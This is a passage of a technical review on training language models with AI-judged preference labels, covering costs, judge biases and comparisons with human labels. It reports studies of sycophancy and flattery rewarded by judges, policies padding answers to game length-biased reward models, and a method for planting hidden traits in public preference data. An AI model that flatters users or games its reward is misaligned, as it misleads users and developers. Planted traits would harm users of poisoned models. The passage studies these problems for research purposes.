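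| Summary dataset, once | 92,000 | $61,600 | $5,300 | $840 |
| Online DPO, 2,000 steps | 256,000 | $172,000 | $14,600 | $2,300 |
| Online DPO, 12,000 steps | 1,536,000 | $1,030,000 | $87,700 | $14,000 |

A full online run therefore needs about 17 times as many labels as the fixed dataset. People could not realistically provide them, even for a million dollars, because each batch has to be labelled before the next step. At current prices, an AI judge is affordable for short summaries, but longer responses or longer reasoning by the judge could raise the cost many times over. Online training also needs new labels for every run, whereas a fixed dataset can be reused.

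As with Zephyr, labelling the data for Tülu 3 a single time cost far more than training on it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000. DPO training for the 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which would cost about $160 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed for Zephyr.

Working in rounds is a compromise that takes less compute. Yuan and colleagues' two rounds required at least 131,000 scores, and the model could produce them in large batches before each round of training. Lee and colleagues limited compute by using their smallest model as the live judge, though Guo and colleagues' results show that a weak judge can lower quality.

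Another option is to use two judges. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for AI safety experiments, and the same small model scores them during training. Claude Opus 4.5, which can reason for up to 32,000 tokens about a plan, reviews only a limited number and writes detailed feedback for the Haiku judge to use. The paper treats having Opus score every plan as the upper limit on performance, but considers it impractical for training language models.

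## Whether AI labels add anything beyond imitating a stronger model

Zephyr learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo during SFT and from the stronger GPT-4 during DPO. Its gains from DPO may therefore reflect the value of preferences, or only that GPT-4 is a better teacher. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many open recipes had the same mismatch, because popular SFT datasets such as ShareGPT, Alpaca and UltraChat relied on GPT-3.5 models.

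### Using GPT-4 for answers instead of labels

Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of using a strong model on the same 46,000 or so single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. In the simple way, the strong model answered every prompt and they trained the student on its answers with SFT.

The other way was a full preference pipeline. The student first learned from a teacher's answers to only 10% of the prompts, because more SFT data had barely helped Llama 7B in an earlier test. For each remaining prompt, a judge compared one answer from the teacher with one from the student, and the student was then trained on these preferences with DPO. Comparing two of the student's own answers is more common, but the researchers got better models by including the teacher's.

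GPT-4 or Claude labelled the preference pairs, and the same model then scored the trained students on AlpacaEval with the same prompt template. This should have favoured the preference pipeline, because it trained students on the preferences of the model that scored them.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding preference training after SFT on its answers often raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that two-step pipeline for every base model, including those from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The same pattern held with Claude. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, preference training added little or nothing to SFT.

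GPT-4 may have overrated the student models that had learned to write like it, a bias the Zephyr team also acknowledged. No people rated the outputs, so it is unclear whether they would have found the two kinds of student equally good. Still, much of the gain that open recipes credited to preferences probably came from using a stronger model.

AI labels may cost more than answers written by the stronger model. For a 100-token prompt and 300-token answers, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, writing one answer costs 2.1 cents, while reading two answers in both orders costs 4.2 cents. People find comparing answers easier than writing them, so Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to RLHF.

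### Swapping the pairs between two models

Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels than most of the other models did. Its own answers might have made poor training pairs, or the model might have been unable to learn much from any pairs. To find out, the researchers trained Llama 7B on the pairs made for Mistral 7B and vice versa. These are the AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors:

| Model trained | On Llama 7B's pairs | On Mistral 7B's pairs |
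|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% ± 1.8 | 47.6% ± 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% ± 1.6 | 71.1% ± 1.6 |

Changing the pairs made a difference of 2.6 points, which could easily be chance, while changing the model made a difference of 23.5. Llama 7B's answers were therefore not the main problem.

The swap was probably smaller than it sounds, though. If the researchers built these pairs in their usual way, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in every pair in both sets, and only the other answer changed. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of good labels, because GPT-4 labelled both sets.

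### Why labels on weak answers may not be enough

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible explanation with a bandit problem, a simple decision problem in which a policy picks one of several actions and receives a reward. Their example has 100 actions, ranked by true reward. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile, and the student around the 40th.

The researchers trained the imitating policy on 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For preference training, they drew 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled them with the true reward, and fitted a reward model. They then computed the best policy using the exact formula from the derivation of DPO, with the student in place of the SFT model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, preference training improved the student, but the imitating policy still earned a higher average reward.

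A simplified version shows why. Assume that the student's choices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $s$ of 8 ranks, and that the reward rises evenly from 0 to 1, or by $c = 0.01$ per rank. If the reward model learns this perfectly, the formula moves the whole curve up by

$$\frac{s^2 c}{\beta} = \frac{64 \times 0.01}{0.1} = 6.4 \text{ ranks}$$

The result depends on where the student starts:

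| Student's average rank | Share of its actions above rank 80 | Average rank after preference training | Average rank after imitating the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | less than one in a million | 46 | 80 |
| 60 | 0.6% | 66 | 80 |
| 75 | 27% | 81 | 80 |

The student that starts at 40 gets perfect labels and still ends far below the teacher. Its million sampled actions probably include none above rank 80, so the labels can't reward actions at that level. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.016 would in theory move the student to 80, but the policy would then depend on the reward model's unreliable scores for actions that rarely appeared in its training data.

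The student that starts at 75 already picks actions better than the teacher's average about a quarter of the time. Preference training makes those actions more common, and the student overtakes the teacher. Imitation could not do this, because it copies the teacher's poor choices along with the good ones.

The bandit explains only part of the experimental results. Both actions in each of its pairs come from the student, whereas each pair in the experiments included an answer from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, every pair contained a strong answer, yet preference training added almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models of the time may have had little more to gain.

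### Preference training after strong SFT

Developers have continued to use preference training on models that had already learned from strong teachers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes a case in which further imitation did harm. The developers had trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.3 million SFT examples, many with reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They then tried two ways of using new responses from Qwen3 32B:

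| Training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original SFT | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on Qwen3 32B's responses | 64.5 |
| DPO, preferring Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 |

Qwen3 32B scores 83.2, so it was still much stronger than the student, but the developers suspect that its responses were weaker than the examples the student had already seen.

The advantage lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards. The average reached 71.9 when this stage followed SFT directly, and 74.1 when it followed SFT and DPO. Each figure comes from one evaluation run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

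These results answer part of Sharma and colleagues' challenge, since the student learned something from the pairs that it did not learn by copying the better responses. But they don't show that a judge adds anything, because the developers marked the larger model's response as the chosen one without having a judge compare the two.

### Preferring the larger model's response

Geng and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what the student already writes.

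The first test used a trivial skill, writing bold section headings. Before tuning, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses preferred over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings changed it very little. The model had learned from the preference pairs to write more headings, but not to stop at three.

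The researchers also proved a version of the idea for a simple classifier. Such a classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on its cosine $\alpha$ with the correct direction:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

A student with 80% accuracy has an $\alpha$ of 0.81, while teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy have 0.59 and 0.31. Copying either teacher would tend to make the student worse. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the other's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 towards the correct direction. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are mostly unrelated to the student's errors, so they do little harm if training stops in time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs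 would improve the student.

For the main experiment, the researchers replaced Tülu 3's GPT-4o-judged preference data. They took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model on each dataset and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 |
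| Original Tülu 3 pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages only 57.5, about the same as the SFT model. Even so, DPO with its responses as the chosen ones helped more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but the models they trained started as base models with no instruction training. The Tülu model had already learned from GPT-4o and human writers, so it probably had less to gain from imitation.

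The most direct test of the judge kept the Qwen responses and changed only the labels. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, so it reversed roughly 50,000 of the 265,000 labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 for the model trained on the size rule's labels. It scored 4.7 points higher on TruthfulQA but did worse on AlpacaEval 2, possibly because it wrote longer responses and the benchmark corrects for length.

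The size of the quality gap mattered more. The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate samples of their responses from 1 to 5. Students generally improved more as the average gap widened, until the gains levelled off at about 0.55 points. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion one made it worse. In those runs, training lowered the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which may be especially harmful when both are better than the student's own.

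Model size is a poor guide to safety. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6 and the smaller 1.5B model scored 71.1. Training the student to prefer the larger model's responses lowered its score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training it on the judged Tülu 3 pairs instead lowered the score to 79.1, so using a judge did not prevent the drop.

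### Combining the size rule with a judge

For its reasoning model, the Allen Institute used 200,000 prompts and relied entirely on the size rule, partly because there were too few open reasoning models to supply varied responses for a judge. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, it used about 260,000 prompts and combined the rule with judged pairs.

The developers had first tried to update the UltraFeedback method with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and better models to write the responses. This did no better than their older dataset. They suspected that the responses were now all so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. So they made sure that weak models supplied some of the responses, and always rejected the one with the lowest score. *Olmo 3* gives these results for a development version with 7 billion parameters:

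| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | Following precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 83.2 |
| Older dataset from Olmo 2 | 55.5 | 84.5 |
| Updated judge and models | 55.4 | 80.8 |
| Same, with weak models added and the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 | 78.6 |
| Size rule and judged pairs combined | 60.4 | 83.0 |

A better judge helped only after the developers gave it responses that clearly differed. The judged pairs and the size rule then gave almost the same average.

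Combining the size rule with judged pairs raised the average by another 2.8 points over the size rule alone, but about 1.9 of those points come from a single reasoning benchmark, BigBench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. This makes the average gain weaker evidence that the two methods complement each other. The clearest other gain is on IFEval, where adding judged pairs restored nearly all of the 4.6 points lost with the size rule alone.

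### Tests in 2026

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One tested the size rule on reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to mathematics problems over a 3-billion-parameter model's, without checking any answers. This worked about as well as training on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, in which a solution with the correct answer was preferred to one with a wrong answer.

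The Capital One researchers also made pairs in which a single model had written both solutions. The student scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training on these pairs. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, the best result, but even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones gave a small improvement. The researchers conclude that much of what the student learns concerns the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the answer is right. However, all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions scored within 1.1 points of one another, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

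A judge was still useful for selecting data. When GPT-OSS-120b rated the reasoning in each solution, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The main results don't include a comparison with 5,000 random pairs, so the full set may have been larger than necessary.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from the size rule. They took the prompts from a judged dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and generated new responses with pairs of models, one larger and one smaller. The original judged data raised the Olmo model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the size rule lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several pairs. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from the size rule than from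 the judged data.

The researchers blame habits that distinguish the two models without making either response better. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who saw only whether each response had bullet points, and guessed when both or neither did, could pick out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

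If a habit appears in 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, guessing the label from that habit is 70% accurate. Adding more prompts doesn't lower this accuracy, because the same habit marks the chosen response throughout the dataset. When the responses come from many models, a habit common in the chosen response of one pair may be common in the rejected response of another, so it predicts the label less well.

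The chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs from two Qwen3 models, compared with 55% of the judged pairs. Two Olmo 2 pairings had no such length bias but still gave poor results. On grade-school math problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate one pairing's chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly.

Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, and preferred the response from the model with the better benchmark scores. Three of the four students they tested gained more than they had from single pairings. Gemma 2 2B's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. But the results stayed well below those from the judged data, even though roughly the same models wrote the responses for both. This gap is the best evidence here that the judge's choices matter. The judge may have helped mainly by picking the best of several responses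 to each prompt, which a ranking of whole models cannot do.

The conflict with the earlier results remains unexplained. Geng and colleagues had also tested the size rule on Olmo 2 7B, where it raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0, while the judged data raised it to 54.8. The later study used a smaller Olmo model, different pairings and different benchmarks, and any of these could explain the conflict.

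### When individual verdicts matter

If one response comes from a clearly better model, a judge's verdict on that pair adds little, because knowing which model wrote each response is usually enough to predict the label. In the Qwen experiment, GPT-4o checked every pair and changed a fifth of the labels, but this brought no overall gain. A developer with a limited budget may do better by ensuring that the responses differ in quality and come from many models.

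Individual verdicts matter more when knowing which model wrote a response is a poor guide to its quality, as it was for precise instructions and safety. They are also needed for on-policy pairs in which the same model wrote both responses. Those responses are often similar in quality, which is when judges are least reliable.

All these comparisons scored the trained models with benchmarks or AI judges, and none tested whether people preferred a model trained with a judge to one trained with the size rule. They mostly measured skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, in which larger models tend to be better, whereas qualities such as tone or tact may depend less on size.

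## Judge biases that pass into the trained model

Two judges can get the same score on an agreement test but train very different models. For example, one judge might pick the better response 80% of the time and make its mistakes at random, while another always picks the longer response, which is the better one in 80% of pairs.

The first judge's mistakes are random. If one kind of response is better than another, about four labels in five favour it, and a reward model trained on enough of these labels learns the right order. With 11 labels on similar pairs, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. Random errors still narrow the gap between the reward model's scores and increase the number of labels needed.

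The second judge is wrong on every pair in which the shorter response is better, so collecting more labels only repeats the mistake. The reward model learns to score length, and the policy can then get a higher reward by padding its answers. The judge was right 80% of the time only because the longer responses in the original data were usually better, and padding makes answers longer without making them better.

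Developers often check a reward model on held-out pairs labelled by the same judge, which makes the second judge look better. A model that measures length would predict the second judge's labels almost perfectly, while no model could predict more than 80% of the first judge's.

Real judges make both random and systematic errors. Position bias acts mostly like random error once a developer shuffles the order of the responses, but the biases below are systematic.

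### Length and formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) took 200 responses with a given feature, removed the feature, and had models choose between the two versions. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emojis 86.8% and with a list 75.8%. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because a list can make an answer easier to read.

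The researchers then tested how few biased labels can change a reward model. They removed every UltraFeedback pair containing bold text or lists, then added back a few hundred in which only the chosen response had the feature. List pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. In ordinary data, other formatted responses would probably dilute the effect.

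Policies trained against the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger with PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses than with a single round of DPO, probably because a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

A trained model does not inherit all of its judge's biases. When Zhang and colleagues used Zephyr as a reward model, it favoured exclamation marks (72%) but not bold text (37.5%) or emojis (26.5%). They note that UltraFeedback has milder format biases than other data, perhaps because GPT-4 scored specific qualities such as truthfulness. The scoring method may also matter. Zephyr's training made most labelled text less likely, so adding any text to a response may lower its score.

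Deleting all pairs with lists or bold text removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the reward model to give separate scores for quality and format, and penalising any correlation between the quality score and the formatting. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% without lowering accuracy on RewardBench.

### Agreement with the user

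Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small preference for agreement grows during training. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a mistaken user earns $\delta$ more reward than every response that corrects the mistake. If the SFT model agrees with probability $p$ and the best policy with probability $p'$, then

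$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model agrees 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. An advantage of 0.1 for agreement raises the rate to 40%, and an advantage of 0.2 raises it to 65%.

To see how often reward models favor agreement with a user's wrong answer, the researchers gave public reward models questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several responses to each question. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had earned the higher average reward and fell on the others.

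AI judges can also favour flattery, although Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to human labellers and see this as support for AI feedback. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses to users who expressed an opinion, rewriting one response in each pair to flatter the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, and people chose it about 50% of the time.

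A judge that favors flattery about someone's taste in art may still reject a response that endorses a factual error, if it knows the right answer. Neither study trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels to compare their sycophancy.

### Preference leakage

Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a less obvious version of this bias, in which a judge favours a student model because the student learned from the judge or a related model.

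One experiment measured how much a judge favors a model trained on the judge's own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral 7B was fine-tuned on each set of answers. For each pair of these students, both of their teachers then judged which student's answers were better. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

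| Relation between the student's teacher and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini. Between GPT-4o and Llama there was almost no leakage, for reasons that remain unclear.

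The last row matters most for AI feedback. Students that learned only from a judge's choices picked up much less of what the judge favours than students that copied its answers. The paper gives no margin of error for the 5.2% score, which corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47%.

Style and format account for part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the responses to neutralise their style, one pair's score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

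The leakage score alone can't show which judge is wrong, so Li and colleagues also used pairs with human labels. GPT-4's mistakes favoured its student models, such as Vicuna, by 17.8 percentage points more than they favoured other models. A prompt meant to reduce the bias did not help. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3 points.

### When the same judge labels and grades

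GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's preference pairs and then graded Zephyr on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. A judge's scores reflect both the quality of a response and the judge's biases. Training on its labels improves quality and also fits the model to those biases, and scores from the same judge cannot show how much of the gain came from each. For example, the judge above that favours long answers would give very high scores to a policy that had learned only to pad its answers.

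Human evaluation shows how well the policy serves its intended users, although raters have their own biases. Evaluating with an unrelated judge model is cheaper and avoids any favouritism the training judge has towards models trained on its feedback, but it doesn't remove biases that many models share. In the UltraFeedback study, for example, both GPT-4 and Claude favoured the researchers' model more than people did on UltraChat prompts.

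Length-controlled scoring corrects for one shared taste. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, AlpacaEval 2 fits a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma(q + b\,\Delta + c_x)$$

$q$ is the effect of the model, $\Delta$ is how much longer its response is than the baseline's, $b$ is the effect of length, and $c_x$ depends on the instruction. Setting $\Delta$ to zero estimates how often the model would win if both responses were the same length. If $q$ and $c_x$ are 0 and length contributes 0.8, the raw win rate is 69% and the corrected rate is 50%.

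*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that correcting for response length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Proprietary models generally moved up, which suggests that some open models had scored higher by writing longer responses.

AlpacaEval 2's adjustment for length does not remove other biases. Li and colleagues measured a leakage score of 18.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini on the benchmark.

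### Why accuracy hides bad labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how many incorrect labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 human-labelled dialogue pairs, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The test pairs kept their original labels.

Halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses took swaps in 16.3% of pairs for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy barely moved until the damage was severe:

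| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Verdicts changed from the clean model's | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 0.15 |

A halved gap is less worrying than changed choices, because random swaps should narrow the gaps even if the order stays right, and a developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$. With 30% of labels swapped, the model reversed a fifth of its choices, yet lost only 4.5 points of accuracy.

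Scores also came to depend more on length. At 50% noise, when the labels contain no information, the ordinary correlation between score and length falls because the scores bunch together, but the rank correlation is 0.39. The paper compares this with 0.16 for the clean model, but that figure is an ordinary correlation, so the difference doesn't measure the increase. The model can't learn a preference for length from pure noise, so the pattern probably comes from how it processes longer text.

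Wu then used the damaged models to select the best of up to 64 responses. At 50%, the selected responses were necessarily no better than random ones. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. AI judges make many of their mistakes on close pairs, so their errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones. Their errors can also all favor the same feature, and Zhang and colleagues needed under 1% of the data to create a strong preference for lists.

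The experiments used small reward models and did not run full reinforcement learning, so the thresholds may differ for larger systems. Still, good held-out accuracy is weak evidence that AI labels are sound. A developer can learn more by checking whether reward rises with length or formatting, scoring matched pairs that differ in one feature, and reading the top-scoring responses, as Argilla did with UltraFeedback.

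### Labels that work on only one dataset

Testing a reward model on a different dataset can reveal problems that don't show up on held-out pairs from the original. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained small reward models on existing labels, had them label new pairs, and trained larger models on those new labels. They compared each larger model with its small teacher on the original dataset and on others meant to measure the same quality.

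The larger models often beat their teachers on the dataset they were trained on, but on other datasets they gained less or did worse. A Qwen model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

The researchers suspect that training on weak labels replaces general knowledge about good responses with habits specific to one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the larger model when its internal representations drift from those of the original pretrained model. It had the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But a Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

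Some failure to transfer is unavoidable because the datasets come from different labellers who disagree about what is helpful. Human-labelled data has the same problem.

### Traits unrelated to the task

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the original experiments, a teacher model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Anthropic researchers found that traits did not reliably transfer between models with different starting points.

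In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels alone can carry such a trait. A neutral student model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A copy of the same model served as judge, and the researchers measured how much the probability it assigned to each list increased when it was told to love a certain animal. They labeled the list with the largest increase as the chosen response and the one with the smallest as the rejected response.

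They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs reversed. The first student was more likely than the second to name the judge's animal on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. Real judges rarely work this way, though. When the judge stated its choices in text, the effect was much weaker, and with an ordinary model as judge, it went in the opposite direction.

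*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) moved closer to ordinary training by using the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO. The student wrote numbers or invented syllables, and the score was the likelihood the judge assigned to them. The judge's favourite animal measurably affected the student in 17 of 48 settings.

The effects were small. A mid-sized effect changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's answers hardly changed. The bias passed through fairly ordinary scoring patterns. A judge that favored an animal gave higher scores to syllables that shared letters with the animal's name, or to larger or smaller numbers. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from another model family. They did find that a judge's preference for undesirable answers, such as rude ones, could carry over to the student's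 answers.

Carefully selected data can cross between families. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from an ordinary preference dataset and a teacher with a special instruction $s$, such as to answer in Spanish. For each pair they computed

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}$$

which measures how much the instruction makes the teacher favour the chosen response over the rejected one. They kept only the pairs with the highest values. Each pair has a tiny correlation with the trait, and these correlations would normally cancel out, but in the selected pairs they add up. Students trained on them answered in Spanish although the data contained none. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes similar transfer from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 teacher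 to four unrelated models.

Because this method deliberately selects pairs for the trait and an ordinary judge does not, it is better evidence that someone could plant a trait in a public dataset than that AI labels routinely carry one. Reading the pairs would not reveal a planted trait.

### Human labels are biased too

Replacing the judge with people would not remove all of these biases. Zhang and colleagues compared the average length of chosen and rejected responses in three datasets:

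| Dataset | Labeller | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | People | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words | 175 words | 13% |

People on Arena favoured longer responses more than GPT-4 did in UltraFeedback, but less than it did in AlpacaEval. The prompts and responses differ between the datasets, so the table can't show whether GPT-4 is more biased towards length than people are.

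Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human and model choices more fairly by collecting both on the same matched pairs. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at 0.36 with those of a strong reward model. People and models agreed most about lists, which both favored.

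In the data used to train those reward models, annotators chose the response with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when the other response lacked one. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of the matched pairs. A reward model can therefore turn a mild preference in its training labels into a strong one, even when the labels come from humans.

People may also reward things they don't say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people's ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with measures of the qualities they had been asked about. Some human errors are also systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labellers who work under the same conditions may share a bias that agreement checks would not detect.

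Wu also tested how firmly people and models hold their choices. Fifty crowdworkers compared pairs of responses, and for some pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They did not object 91% of the time, and many explained why the rejected response was better. Wu told 15 AI judges that they had made the opposite choice, and nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu told judges that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, a typical judge switched about 91% of the time. Wu did not pressure the crowdworkers in this way.

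## Deciding which labels should still come from people

Systems that replace human preference labels still use people for some tasks. To work out how much effort AI feedback saves, a developer has to count those people and identify which of them a project with human labels would also have needed.

### Human work behind AI labels

The remaining human labels are easiest to count in Google's comparison of RLAIF and RLHF, where AI labels replaced more than 170,000 human ones. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each of three tasks, or roughly 10,000 in all, to choose the AI judge's prompts. They then tested the finished policies by having three raters assess each of about 2,000 sets of responses, which gave about 18,000 ratings of single responses.

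The 10,000 human labels for choosing prompts add to the cost of using a judge, although Google got them free from existing datasets. A developer starting a new summary task would pay about $2,300 for 3,500 of them at 67 cents each, nearly three times the $840 that Claude Opus 5.5 would charge to label all 92,000 pairs. Since the best prompt improved agreement by only one to three points, a small team should probably write one sensible prompt instead of buying these labels. The final ratings are not an extra cost of using a judge, because a developer who trains on human labels needs them too.

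Other systems depend on human labels that somebody else paid for. Zephyr's developers collected none, but OpenAI had used human feedback to train both of Zephyr's teachers and has not published how much it used. Each new project still saves money, because OpenAI paid for those labels once and thousands of developers can benefit from them.

With AI feedback, people still have to write the principles or rubrics, supply correct answers for questions the judge gets wrong, and read the responses that score suspiciously well. This takes far fewer hours than labelling 100,000 pairs but requires more skilled people, so the number of labels avoided overstates the saving.

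### Mixing human and AI labels

The simplest way to use both human and AI labels is to train on them together. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries. They sampled new summaries from their RLHF and SFT policies, used PaLM 2 L to generate preference labels for them, and trained a reward model on the combined human and AI labels.

People preferred the mixed policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone. After correction for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. In a direct comparison with the human-label policy, the mixed policy won 48% of the time. The AI labels brought no visible gain and may have done slight harm, though none of the uncorrected differences was statistically significant.

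This was a single experiment with a 2023 judge. Lee and colleagues suggest that it might work better to train with AI labels first and then collect human labels on the improved policy's responses, or to add far more AI labels than human ones.

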